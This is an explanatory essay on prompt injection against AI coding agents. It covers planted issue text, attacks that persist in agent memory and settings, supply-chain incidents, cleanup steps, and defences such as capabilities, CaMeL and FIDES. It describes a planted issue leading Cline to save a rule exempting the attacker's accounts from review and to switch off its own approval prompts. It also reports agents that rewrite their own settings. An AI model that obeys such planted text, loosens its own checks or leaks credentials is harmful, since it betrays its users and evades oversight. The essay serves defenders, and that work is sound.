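A company can record every command an agent runs without the privacy concerns raised by monitoring employees, provided it protects any customer data that ends up in the log. Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* has a section on privacy and civil liberties because employees have a legitimate interest in not being watched all day.

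### Removing the agent's access

When an employee leaves, NIST's catalogue calls for disabling their access and revoking their credentials. This normally ends an insider's attack because the person with bad intent loses access. Switching off a hijacked agent is still the right first step because it stops the next run and, unlike suspending an innocent colleague, hurts nobody.

But the planted text may have spread by then. Many agents keep memory files, which they load at the start of each session, and settings that control what they may do without asking. Li and colleagues identified 1,761 routes in 12 agents by which text might reach a place that the agent trusts more or keeps for longer. They tried each route with a harmless instruction, deleted the original text, and started the agent again on an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the instruction was still there in 1,315 cases,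 and the agent acted on it in 1,034.

One full demonstration began with an ordinary issue. The user had warned the agent, Cline, about planted instructions and had not allowed it to run commands. The attack still got Cline to save a rule exempting the attacker's accounts from review and to change its own settings so that it would no longer ask before running commands. Deleting the issue afterward would not have helped, because a new session would have loaded the saved rule, and the user might not have known the rule existed.

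Ten of the 12 agents could rewrite their own settings when running in a mode that skips approval prompts. Claude Code and Aider still asked the user first.

When a company withdraws an agent's access, it should also restore the agent's memory and settings from a copy made before the agent read the planted text. It should find all other runs that read the same text and review their changes again. Finding those runs takes minutes if the company has a log of what each agent read; otherwise, it has to guess how far back to look.

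## Which account-compromise controls still work against a hijacked agent?

Defences against account compromise check that whoever is using an account is its rightful owner. In the login example, a coding agent adds the extra condition because an outsider requested it in an issue, but the rightful owner is still using the account. The agent runs on the company's machine with the token the company issued, so it passes identity checks. If the planted text instead makes the agent leak a key, the outsider has to use that key, so several of these defences become useful again.

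| Control | If the agent writes the harmful change | If the agent leaks a credential |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | No effect | Protects a leaked password, but seldom a leaked token |
| Device-bound credentials | No effect | Stop use elsewhere, but not on the agent's own machine |
| Unusual-login detection | No effect | Works if it also watches what the credential does |
| Short-lived tokens | No effect | Defeat a slow thief, but not an automated one |
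| Publishing without stored tokens | No effect | Leaves no publishing key to leak |
| Signed commits | No effect | Block some uses of a stolen token |
| Provenance attestation | No effect | Exposes a release made outside the usual workflow, if somebody checks |
| Revocation | Stops the current run, but the text remains | Locks out the thief, if it covers every credential |

### Checks on who is logging in

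Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code from a phone or a touch on a security key. In the login example, the maintainer legitimately passes this check and then assigns the issue to the agent. An agent running in a workflow can't touch a security key, so platforms issue tokens that work without a second factor. Multi-factor authentication therefore does little once an agent has leaked a token.

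An attacker compromised TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, without using anyone's password. On 11 May 2026 the attacker published 84 harmful versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that every maintainer used two-factor authentication and that there was no stored publishing token to steal. The attacker ran their own code inside TanStack's release workflow, which had permission to publish. No coding agent took part, but a hijacked agent that can run commands could give an attacker similar access, as one probably did at Cline.

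The second factor is more useful at release. npm now offers staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) argues that this would have stopped the attackers who published harmful Red Hat packages in June 2026, but notes that projects have to turn it on. It would also stop an outsider with a leaked publishing key. It would help much less if the agent had written the extra condition, because the maintainer would be approving a release they had ordered, containing a change that someone had already merged.

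A device-bound credential works only with a secret key that never leaves one machine. A passkey, for example, signs a fresh challenge from a particular website, so a fake site can't reuse the signature. Some services bind login sessions in a similar way, so a copied session doesn't work on the thief's computer. Most tokens that coding agents hold aren't bound to a device and work for anyone who has a copy. A company can get some of the same protection by accepting a token only from certain network addresses.

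Even a device-bound key would not stop an attacker who uses it on that device. At TanStack, the attacker's code took an identity token from the memory of the machine running the release, then published from the same machine. An attacker could likewise plant text instructing an agent to use a key without revealing it.

Systems that detect unusual logins compare each login with the account owner's habits, such as their usual city, device and working hours. A hijacked agent writing code makes no unusual login. An attacker may use a leaked token from a new IP address, but workflows often run on rented cloud machines whose addresses change constantly, so a new address is a weak signal.

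Monitoring what the credential does works better. Both TanStack workflow runs that published harmful packages failed because the attacker's code broke the tests. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), an analysis by the project behind the SLSA supply-chain framework, says that an alert on packages published by failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from an outside researcher about 20 minutes after the first release.

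Grafana Labs, a monitoring-software company that the TanStack malware infected, took much longer. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the attackers used a company bot's account to make their first malicious commit at 07:21 UTC on 14 May. The security team learned of a ransom claim about 49 hours later, at 08:30 on 16 May.

### Tokens that expire and tokens nobody stores

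A short-lived token helps only if the thief tries to use it after it expires. At Cline, about two weeks may have passed between the theft of the npm token and its use, and a token that lasted an hour would have expired by then. In the TanStack attack, the release workflow started at 19:15:44 and the first harmful package appeared at 19:20:39, less than five minutes later. A token has to last at least as long as the job that needs it, so expiry can't stop code that acts during the job.

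Limiting what the agent can read works however fast the agent acts. Nakibly and Babo advise projects to keep stored secrets and cloud credentials away from any job that an outsider's issue or comment can start, and to set each workflow's token permissions explicitly. This prevents the agent from leaking keys it has no access to, but it can still write the extra condition.

A project can also publish without storing a token, using what npm calls trusted publishing. The maintainer registers a repository and a workflow filename with npm. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token for that repository and workflow, and npm accepts the release if the details match. Cline switched to this after its incident, and Rizwan says it no longer has any long-lived npm tokens. If Cline had switched earlier, it would have had no leftover token to forget. An attacker who had already altered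 the nightly workflow could still have tried to publish, but only during a run, not two weeks later.

The weakness is that any code running in the registered workflow may be able to publish. In its own account of the attack, reposted as traeai's *Postmortem*, TanStack complains that the arrangement doesn't require a review of each release.

The Red Hat attackers exploited another gap. npm checks the name of a release workflow file but not its content or branch. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), the attackers had taken over a maintainer's GitHub account through malware in an extension for the VS Code editor. The main branch was protected, so they created branches that existed for between one and 73 seconds, each with a counterfeit release workflow under the registered file name, and npm accepted the releases. Red Hat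 counts 32 compromised packages. BoostSecurity quotes Adnan Khan, the researcher who found the Cline weakness, as saying that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token", meaning that thieves will now go after GitHub's personal access tokens.

This matters for coding agents because pushing branches is part of their job. On a project configured like Red Hat's, planted text might lead an agent to publish a harmful release without leaking anything or waiting for a merge. Nobody has reported such a case, and the agent would need permission to edit workflow files. GitHub's standard token for workflow jobs lacks that permission, but an agent using a developer's credentials may have it. BoostSecurity's remedy is to tie publishing to a GitHub environment, a setting that can restrict releases to protected branches. With that restriction, the agent's change would have to be merged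 before it could be released.

### What does a valid signature or attestation prove?

A valid commit signature shows only who controlled the signing key, so a hijacked agent's harmful commit can carry one. Signatures help more against a leaked token. If a project accepts only signed commits, it will reject an ordinary push from a thief who has the token but not the signing key. This protection is incomplete because GitHub signs changes that people make through its website, which a thief with a live login session can also use.

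Signatures can also expose someone who impersonates an agent. The TanStack attacker wrote a malicious commit under the invented author name "claude", with an address that looked like one of GitHub's, but Anthropic's agent wasn't involved. An investigator who trusted the name might have spent days looking for planted text that didn't exist.

A provenance attestation proves which repository, commit and workflow the build system recorded for a package, but not that the source code was harmless or that anyone reviewed it.

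A missing attestation can still be revealing. Whoever published Cline 2.3.0 had an npm token but did not use Cline's release workflow, and so could not have produced a genuine attestation linking the package to a run of that workflow. Rizwan does not say outright that 2.3.0 lacked one, but no such run existed for it to record. How much the gap tells a user depends on how often genuine releases have the same gap:

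$$\frac{P(\text{theft} \mid \text{missing})}{P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{missing})} = \frac{P(\text{theft})}{P(\text{genuine})} \times \frac{P(\text{missing} \mid \text{theft})}{P(\text{missing} \mid \text{genuine})}$$

If a thief's releases never have attestations and one genuine release in a hundred lacks one, a missing attestation multiplies the odds of theft by 100. If genuine releases never have attestations either, a missing one doesn't change the odds. According to Rizwan, Cline's releases have attestations from 2.4.0 onwards, so an ordinary user in February may not have thought a missing one strange. The axios takeover is a clearer example for users, since the project's previous release had an attestation and the malicious 1.14.1 did not.

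In 2026, harmful releases began to appear with valid attestations. CybelAngel calls the TanStack attack the first documented case on npm. The attacker opened a pull request from a fork, and a badly configured workflow ran its code with the project's privileges. That code put altered files in the shared cache, much as Khan had described at Cline. The real release workflow then loaded those files, and the attestations correctly listed TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch.

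npm's built-in attestations reach SLSA Build Level 2, where a hosted service does the build and signs the record. Build Level 3 also requires that one build cannot alter the cache another build uses, and that no build can reach the signing secrets. Several news reports said that the TanStack packages had reached Level 3, but SLSA says that the build platform did not meet the requirements and that one that did would have prevented the cache tampering. By the same reasoning, such a platform should have blocked the route from Cline's issue-reading agent to the publishing token. Level 3 does not protect against an extra condition in the source code, because an isolated build will still include it.

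In the Red Hat case, the attestation contained the evidence of the attack because it listed the throwaway branch, but nobody's tools checked the branch. A public log still holds that entry, although npm has removed the package. The CyberSec Guru describes a third case later in 2026, in which the attacker also abused the project's own publishing workflow, this time for a package that generates code for web interfaces. That report is less detailed than the accounts of the other two.

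For protection, a user therefore has to check more than whether an attestation exists. In this table, "flags" means the check would have raised an alarm.

| Check by the user | Cline 2.3.0 | TanStack | Red Hat | Login change written by a hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an attestation? | Flags, if users expect one | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Does it list the expected repository and workflow? | Nothing to check | Passes | Passes | Passes |
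| Does it list a release branch? | Nothing to check | Passes | Flags | Passes |
| Did the workflow run succeed? | No run to check | Flags | Not reported | Passes |
| Does an independent build from the main branch match? | Flags | Flags | Flags | Passes |

The last check is the strongest of the five because it compares the package with the source code without relying on the original build system. It requires a build that gives identical output each time, which many projects can't yet manage. The hijacked agent passes this check too, because its harmful line is in the source code.

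### Cleaning up after a stolen credential

Revoking a credential makes a service stop accepting it, and rotating it also issues a replacement. These steps fix most of the problem when a credential is stolen, but only if they cover everything the thief could have copied. Grafana Labs rotated its credentials on the day the malware first ran and believed it had replaced them all, but it missed one. The attackers used that credential to copy its repositories, then demanded a ransom.

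Cline made a similar mistake with its npm token. Rizwan says Cline now tests whether the old credential still works instead of relying on a management page. Grafana took the safer course the second time. On 16 May, about an hour and a half after dealing with the GitHub applications it knew were affected, it suspended all of its GitHub applications. By the next afternoon it had identified and reverted all the code changes made by the application accounts linked to the attackers.

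The review took much longer. Grafana froze non-critical changes on 18 May and began lifting the freeze on 26 May, one repository at a time. A repository could reopen only after a full review and a move to short-term credentials with narrow permissions. Staff completed 1,500 security-focused reviews of pull requests and another 2,300 reviews in a single critical repository. The security firm Mandiant then searched the logs independently and found no evidence of tampering in the code that reaches users.

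Attackers can also make revocation dangerous. Borecraft (2026) describes malware from the TanStack campaign that deletes the victim's files when the stolen token stops working and runs again when someone opens the project in a coding agent. Disconnecting an infected machine and copying its data before revoking the tokens on it is therefore best, if this takes minutes rather than hours.

### Cleaning up after a hijacked agent

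A company whose agent was hijacked has to do most of the same work, and then deal with the text.

| Step | Stolen credential | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the attack | Isolate infected machines and revoke the credential | Switch off the agent and every workflow that starts it |
| Deal with the source | Find out how the thief got the credential | Save a copy of the planted text, delete the original and search for others |
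| Replace credentials | Replace everything the thief could reach | Replace everything the agent could read, unless a log shows that nothing leaked |
| Look for leftovers | Check for new accounts, tokens and altered settings | Also check the agent's memory, instruction files and settings, and shared caches |
| Review changes | Everything done with the credential, from theft to revocation | Every change from any agent run that could have read the text |
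| Start again | Use narrower, shorter-lived credentials | Also try the saved text on a copy of the agent first |

The order of the steps matters more with a hijacked agent, because an agent that can still read the planted text may leak the replacement key too. The company should revoke the old key at once, but keep the new one away from the agent until the text has been removed.

Closing the issue is not enough because its text remains, as Nakibly and Babo found. An agent that looks for duplicate reports reads old issues as part of its normal work, so it may still read the closed one.

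Counting runs until the issue is deleted, rather than until it is closed, can greatly enlarge the review. Suppose an outsider opens an issue on 1 June, a maintainer closes it on 3 June and somebody deletes it on 20 June, on a project with 50 agent runs a day that might read old issues. A team that counted only until the issue closed would check 100 runs, but 950 could have read the text. If the company has logged what each agent read, it may find that only a dozen runs opened the issue, and it can check those first.

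An attack's effects can also remain after its visible source is gone. At TanStack, the attacker emptied and closed the malicious pull request two minutes after the altered files entered the cache, and the release workflow loaded them nearly eight hours later. TanStack eventually deleted every cache entry in all its repositories. An agent that can run commands may be able to alter a cache in the same way, so the company should clear any cache the agent could write to.

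Agent settings deserve the same suspicion. In the Red Hat attack, the attacker also used the stolen account to add files to branches that developers were working on. According to BoostSecurity, these files ran the attacker's program when somebody opened the project in VS Code or started a Claude Code session in it. Removing the harmful packages from npm left these files in place. Checking only the main branch would have missed them, and cleaning only the repository would have left copies on developers' computers. Because a credential thief did this, searching for altered agent settings now belongs in the response to a stolen credential too.

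Reviewing the agent's changes is harder than reviewing a thief's. Grafana could revert everything the compromised bot accounts had changed, because those accounts were delivery tools and could no longer be trusted. But a coding agent may have written most of the company's code that month, and the company will want to keep nearly all of it. Reverting everything would undo fixes, including the one the outsider's issue described. The company has to reread each affected change and compare it with what the maintainer asked for, starting with changes to logins, permissions and the release process. It should also recheck changes that people have already approved, because the reviewer may have read the same planted story.

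## Can a coding agent be built so that attacker text cannot borrow its authority?

This is possible only in part. A company can build an agent so that planted text cannot make it use authority its task doesn't require, even if the model fails to recognise the attack. But planted text can still influence how the agent uses the authority its task does require. In the login example, the agent has to change the login function because of something an outsider wrote, and no design can remove that dependence while keeping the repair. Someone still has to decide whether the change is acceptable.

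Computer scientists developed two relevant techniques long before coding agents existed. Capabilities limit what a program can use, and information-flow control tracks where its data came from.

### What capabilities prevent

Hardy's remedy, the capability, combines a resource's name with the permission to use it in one token. If Tymshare had used capabilities, its staff would have given the compiler one for the statistics file, and each customer would have supplied one for their debugging output.

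*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) identifies two properties that make this work. "No designation without authority" means a program can't refer to a resource unless it has the right to use it. "No ambient authority" means a program must select which right it is using each time it acts. Unix file permissions have neither property. A program opens a file by giving only the file's name, and the system checks whether the user running the program may open it. The paper compares this to a world without keys, where doors open by themselves for the right people.

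They claim that when a name and its permission are inseparable, the common attack of naming a resource the attacker may not access "simply cannot occur". They claim less about other attacks. A program that holds several permissions and tries each one until a request succeeds can still be a confused deputy, because it does not track what each permission was for.

Coding agents usually work more like Unix programs. An agent has one token for a whole repository, plus access to whatever its machine can reach, and it refers to files and commands by name. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) proposes that agents request a narrow capability for each task, such as reading one folder of quarterly reports for a few minutes. If the agent then follows text in a report and tries to delete files, the server refuses because the agent has no capability for deleting. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning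 tools, promises "no confused deputies" from capability systems, but the theory doesn't support a promise that strong.

### What Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) give what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from confused-deputy attacks. They use it to prove that capabilities cannot stop all such attacks.

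Their definition applies to every resource that the attacker would like to alter. Suppose the attacker supplies an input $a$, and let $W(a)$ be what the resource contains after the deputy has finished. Let $D$ be the set of contents that the attacker could have put there with only their own permissions. The program is free from confused-deputy attacks if, for every such resource and every input $a$,

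$$W(a') = W(a)\ \text{ for every other input } a' \qquad \text{or} \qquad W(a) \in D$$

If the first condition holds, the attacker has no control over the resource. If the second holds, the attacker didn't need a deputy.

The billing file fails both conditions. Different source programs would leave different text in the file, and the customer had no permission to write any of it. Capabilities fix this case because the customer cannot offer the billing file as a destination.

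Capabilities do not help when the deputy already has the right to use the resource and the attacker influences only what goes into it. In the simplest example, a privileged program copies a value from a place the attacker can write to into a place the attacker can't. The attacker never names the protected resource, so they don't need a capability for it. Rajani and colleagues suggest SQL injection through a web server as a real case. A hijacked agent that writes the extra login condition is another, because the company gave the agent the right to edit the function and the outsider influenced only what the agent wrote.

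An attacker can influence a program's output without supplying any of its content. Suppose a program writes 41 if a switch is on and 42 if it is off. An attacker who controls the switch chooses the output, although the programmer supplied both numbers. Similarly, an attacker who writes a contribution's description can influence whether an agent that reads it approves or rejects the contribution.

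Rajani and colleagues also prove that capabilities stop every confused-deputy attack if the privileged code never holds a capability for anything the attacker wants to change. They admit that this restriction makes the programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. A coding agent under the same restriction could not edit any code worth attacking, so it would be useless too.

Their definition can count a coding agent as a confused deputy even when it does exactly what the company wants. Suppose an honest user reports that people with accented usernames cannot log in, and the agent fixes the fault. A different report would have led to a different login function, and the user had no permission to write either version, so both conditions fail.

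The compiler has the same problem. Customers legitimately influence the billing file, because the bill depends on the program they submit. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer mark part of a program as endorsed, meaning it intentionally acts on someone else's input, and exclude that part from the definition. In their example, the endorsed part writes only the amount that the operator's formula produces, so a customer can change the bill but can't write whatever they like in the file.

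### An agent that sorts issues and an agent that edits code

Capabilities are most useful for an agent that only sorts issues. It needs to read and label new issues, so the company can give it capabilities for only those two actions. Planted instructions to reveal a password then fail because the agent cannot read one. At Cline, writing to the shared cache would have required a separate capability, which nobody would have had a reason to give an agent that answered issues.

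The sorting agent can still choose the wrong label, so Nakibly and Babo recommend never letting a model's verdict alone open a security gate. If a workflow passes an issue to a more powerful agent whenever the sorting agent labels it safe, an outsider only needs to influence the label to get an issue to that agent.

The company could give the agent that repairs the login check a capability to edit only one file on one branch. The agent could then not change the release workflow or read the publishing key, whatever the outsider asked for. But it could still add the extra condition to the login check, because the repair requires permission to edit that file.

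Narrower capabilities don't solve this. The company could limit the agent to the three lines that look up the username, but somebody would have to find the fault before issuing the capability, and the extra condition might still fit in those lines. The company could even let the agent insert only one particular instruction that handles accents, but whoever wrote that restriction would already have written the repair.

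### Tracking what the outsider influenced

With information-flow control, software attaches a label to each piece of data and passes that label on to anything computed from the data. It then refuses any sensitive action that depends on data with the wrong label. Rajani and colleagues show how this closes the gap that capabilities leave. Suppose there are only two trust levels, 0 for outsiders and 1 for the company. A program may write to one of the company's resources only if

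$$\min(t_{\text{place}},\ t_{\text{content}},\ t_{\text{path}}) = 1$$

where $t_{\text{place}}$ is the trust level of whatever determined where to write, $t_{\text{content}}$ that of whatever determined what to write, and $t_{\text{path}}$ that of whatever determined whether the program would reach this step. Hardy's compiler fails on place, because the customer chose the file. The extra login condition fails on content, and the program that chooses between 41 and 42 fails on path.

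They prove that this rule prevents every confused-deputy attack in their language outside the endorsed parts, however the program is written. But the rule also stops some harmless programs, including ones that no attacker can influence.

The proof assumes a conventional programming language. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) develops a similar theory for programs that call language models. It guarantees that changing untrusted data cannot influence any value the program treats as trusted.

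Language models make the labels coarse, however. When a model reads an issue and forty company files and then writes a line of code, nobody can tell which words of the input produced that line. The software therefore has to give the model's whole output the lowest trust level of anything the model has read, so one outsider's comment makes all later output untrusted. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

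### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL and describes its parts. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the meeting notes to the address in Bob's last email.

1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that fetches the email, gets the address from it and sends the notes there.
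2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the email, a second, quarantined model reads the text. It can return a value in a fixed format, such as an address, but it can't call tools or give the planning model instructions.
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they describe data and are not the access tokens that Hardy proposed.
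5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tags. A policy might refuse to send the notes to an address that came from an email, or might ask the user first.

Planted text in Bob's email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. The text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the system also needs the tags and policies.

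In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office jobs, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed tasks as "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs.

A later test by other researchers found a much larger downside. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* ran several defences with GPT-5.2 on 96 ordinary AgentDojo tasks and on the false-detail attacks described earlier.

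| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable codes added to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which limits tool calls by policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Strict mode matches the full rule above because it tracks the path the program takes as well as the content it handles. If the program takes a different branch depending on what an email says, everything in that branch becomes untrusted. CaMeL was the only defence to stop every attack, but it completed 35 of the 96 tasks, compared with 83 for the undefended agent. The researchers also extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answer to the user, which may account for some of the lost tasks.

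In its normal mode, which doesn't track path, CaMeL let 23.1% of the attacks through, barely fewer than the 25.0% it let through with no data tracking. The researchers traced this to a bug that removed the tags whenever the quarantined model extracted a value, and they reported it to CaMeL's developers. A proof about a design does not rule out bugs like this in its implementation.

CaMeL's protection of the plan made little measurable difference in this test because the undefended agent almost never followed planted instructions. The argument for protecting the plan is that it would still work against cleverer instructions that the model would follow. None of these tasks involved writing code.

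### Microsoft's FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), by a group at Microsoft, presents FIDES, an agent whose planner chooses each step after receiving the result of the last one. CaMeL's planning model instead writes its whole program at the start.

FIDES labels every tool result. It can hide a result from an untrusted source and give the planner a placeholder instead. The planner can pass the placeholder to another tool, or have a separate model answer a narrow question about the hidden text, such as whether it mentions a date. The planner can also read the text directly, but from then on FIDES treats its decisions as untrusted, and policies can block sensitive actions. The researchers report "a modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo compared with agents that have no such guarantees.

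This resembles the rule that David C passed on, under which a model that processes someone's text should drop to that person's privileges.

### When the outsider's issue is the task

CaMeL and FIDES work best when the user's request specifies what to do and the untrusted text only fills in details. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that for some tasks, the required steps are written in the untrusted data. In a task like "Fix this issue", the planning model can't choose the steps without reading that data, and reading it breaks the isolation.

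A planning model could try to get around this with a generic program: read the issue, find the fault, edit the login function, run the tests and open a pull request. The outsider could not add a step to this program, but a model that had read the issue would still have to write the edit. The software would therefore correctly label every new line as untrusted, including the genuine repair. A policy based on those labels would have to either block the whole job or let the extra condition into the repository along with the repair.

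*Twin Agent* (2026) attempts a compromise designed for coding. An Explore Agent reads the issue and the repository, and can pass a hint to a Safe Agent, which can edit the code and run commands but never sees the issue. The paper tests this design on a modified version of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real faults reported on GitHub. The modified issues contain added instructions that tell the agent to do something unrelated, such as writing or deleting a file.

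How well this protects the login function depends on how much information the hint can carry. If the hint could only name one of a project's 1,000 functions, it would carry about 10 bits ($\log_2 1000 \approx 10$). A hijacked Explore Agent could then direct the Safe Agent to the wrong function, but it couldn't describe a way past the password check, which it could easily do in a hundred characters. A shorter hint is safer, but the Safe Agent would have to work out from the code alone why accented usernames fail.

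The attacks in this benchmark are also cruder than the login example. An instruction to delete a file is unrelated to the reported fault, so it is unlikely to look like part of a useful hint. But a request for an extra login condition could pass as a detail of the repair, so success against the cruder attacks wouldn't show that the design stops it.

The Safe Agent also has to trust the repository, so merging a contribution amounts to endorsing it for every later agent. A maintainer who accepts an outsider's documentation page has judged it as documentation, but probably never considered whether it would be safe for an agent to follow as instructions.

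### What should a person endorse?

Before code that depends on an outsider's text can reach customers, someone has to endorse something, and the company can choose what.

| What the person endorses | What they have to read | What the outsider can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| The issue, before the agent reads it | The whole issue, including text that GitHub doesn't display | Anything the person overlooks or finds plausible |
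| A short description of the fault | A sentence or two | Which fault the agent works on |
| The finished change | Every changed line | Anything the person overlooks in the code |

A short description looks best for the login check. The maintainer writes that customers with accented usernames cannot log in, and the agent works from that sentence without seeing the issue. The outsider can then influence the agent only through words the maintainer chose. A person could also review hints passed between agents, since two sentences can be read much more carefully than a long issue.

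The disadvantage is that the agent can't see the error messages, logs and steps for reproducing the fault that good bug reports contain, so it will fail more often. If a maintainer pastes the log into the description, the outsider's text can reach the agent again.

The formal theory can't be used to judge whether an endorsement is wise, because its definition excludes whatever someone has endorsed. The billing example is reassuring only because the operator's formula leaves the customer so little room. A company could restrict some code in a similar way by requiring proof that the login function never accepts a login unless the password matches, and checking that proof with software the agent can't change. The check would reject the extra condition no matter who asked for it. Trying a wrong password on every existing account would be easier, but it would miss a condition written for an account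 the attacker hasn't opened yet.

For most changes, a company has to rely on a person's judgement, but at the company that He et al. studied, about a third of pull requests received no human review.

### Filtering text by author

Some simpler measures need no new architecture. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing the hidden text that outsiders write and keeping what the project's own members and bots write. Software outside the model has to do this, using GitHub's record of which account posted each comment. The model receives the author's name as part of the text, and *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* found that outsiders can forge it there.

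Such a filter would have removed the hidden text in up to 30 of the 43 attacks in the census. The other 13 came from the repository owner's account, which a filter would normally trust. A project's bot can also carry an outsider's words past the filter, as happened at Kings_Herald.

It is hard to tell who belongs to a project. GitHub labels organisation members as contributors if their membership is private, so Nakibly and Babo had to search commit histories to identify the project leads among them. A filter that accepted only listed members would discard what those leads wrote, while accepting all contributors would let in text from anyone who had once had a small correction merged.

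The filter could also remove outsiders' visible text, as GitHub does with comments for its own agent. But a project that hid every outsider's issue from its agent could no longer use the agent to work on reports from the public.

### Removing hidden comments

Removing every hidden comment, whoever wrote it, is simpler still. This ended compliance in the census replay, but it would also remove a lot of legitimate text, mostly notes that projects leave for their own agents. In one project, an agent claims a task by posting a hidden comment, then waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the first claim wins. Other projects use hidden comments to instruct contributors' agents to leave part of a form for a human to fill in, or to set the language an AI reviewer writes in.

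Hidden coordination messages rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests between June and September 2026. Removing all hidden comments would break this coordination, and Nakibly and Babo mention a platform that already removes them.

Filtering by author breaks less, but it would still remove some of the project's own text, because GitHub copies template notes into an outsider's contribution under the outsider's name. The filter could keep hidden text that matches the project's template files, a comparison the researchers used to sort their findings. They also suggest replacing hidden comments that grant permission with a signal only maintainers can set, such as a label.

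Neither kind of filter would stop the login attack if the outsider wrote the request in plain view, as whoever planted the text at Cline did.

### Isolating the agent

Isolation means running the agent on a disposable machine with no stored secrets and little or no network access. This limits the damage if the agent runs a poisoned test. Cutting off the network alone would not protect stored secrets, because an agent that can still post comments or open pull requests can put a password in one, where the attacker can read it.

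Isolation does not stop the extra login condition. The company wants the agent's pull request, so the pull request has to leave the machine, and it contains the outsider's line.
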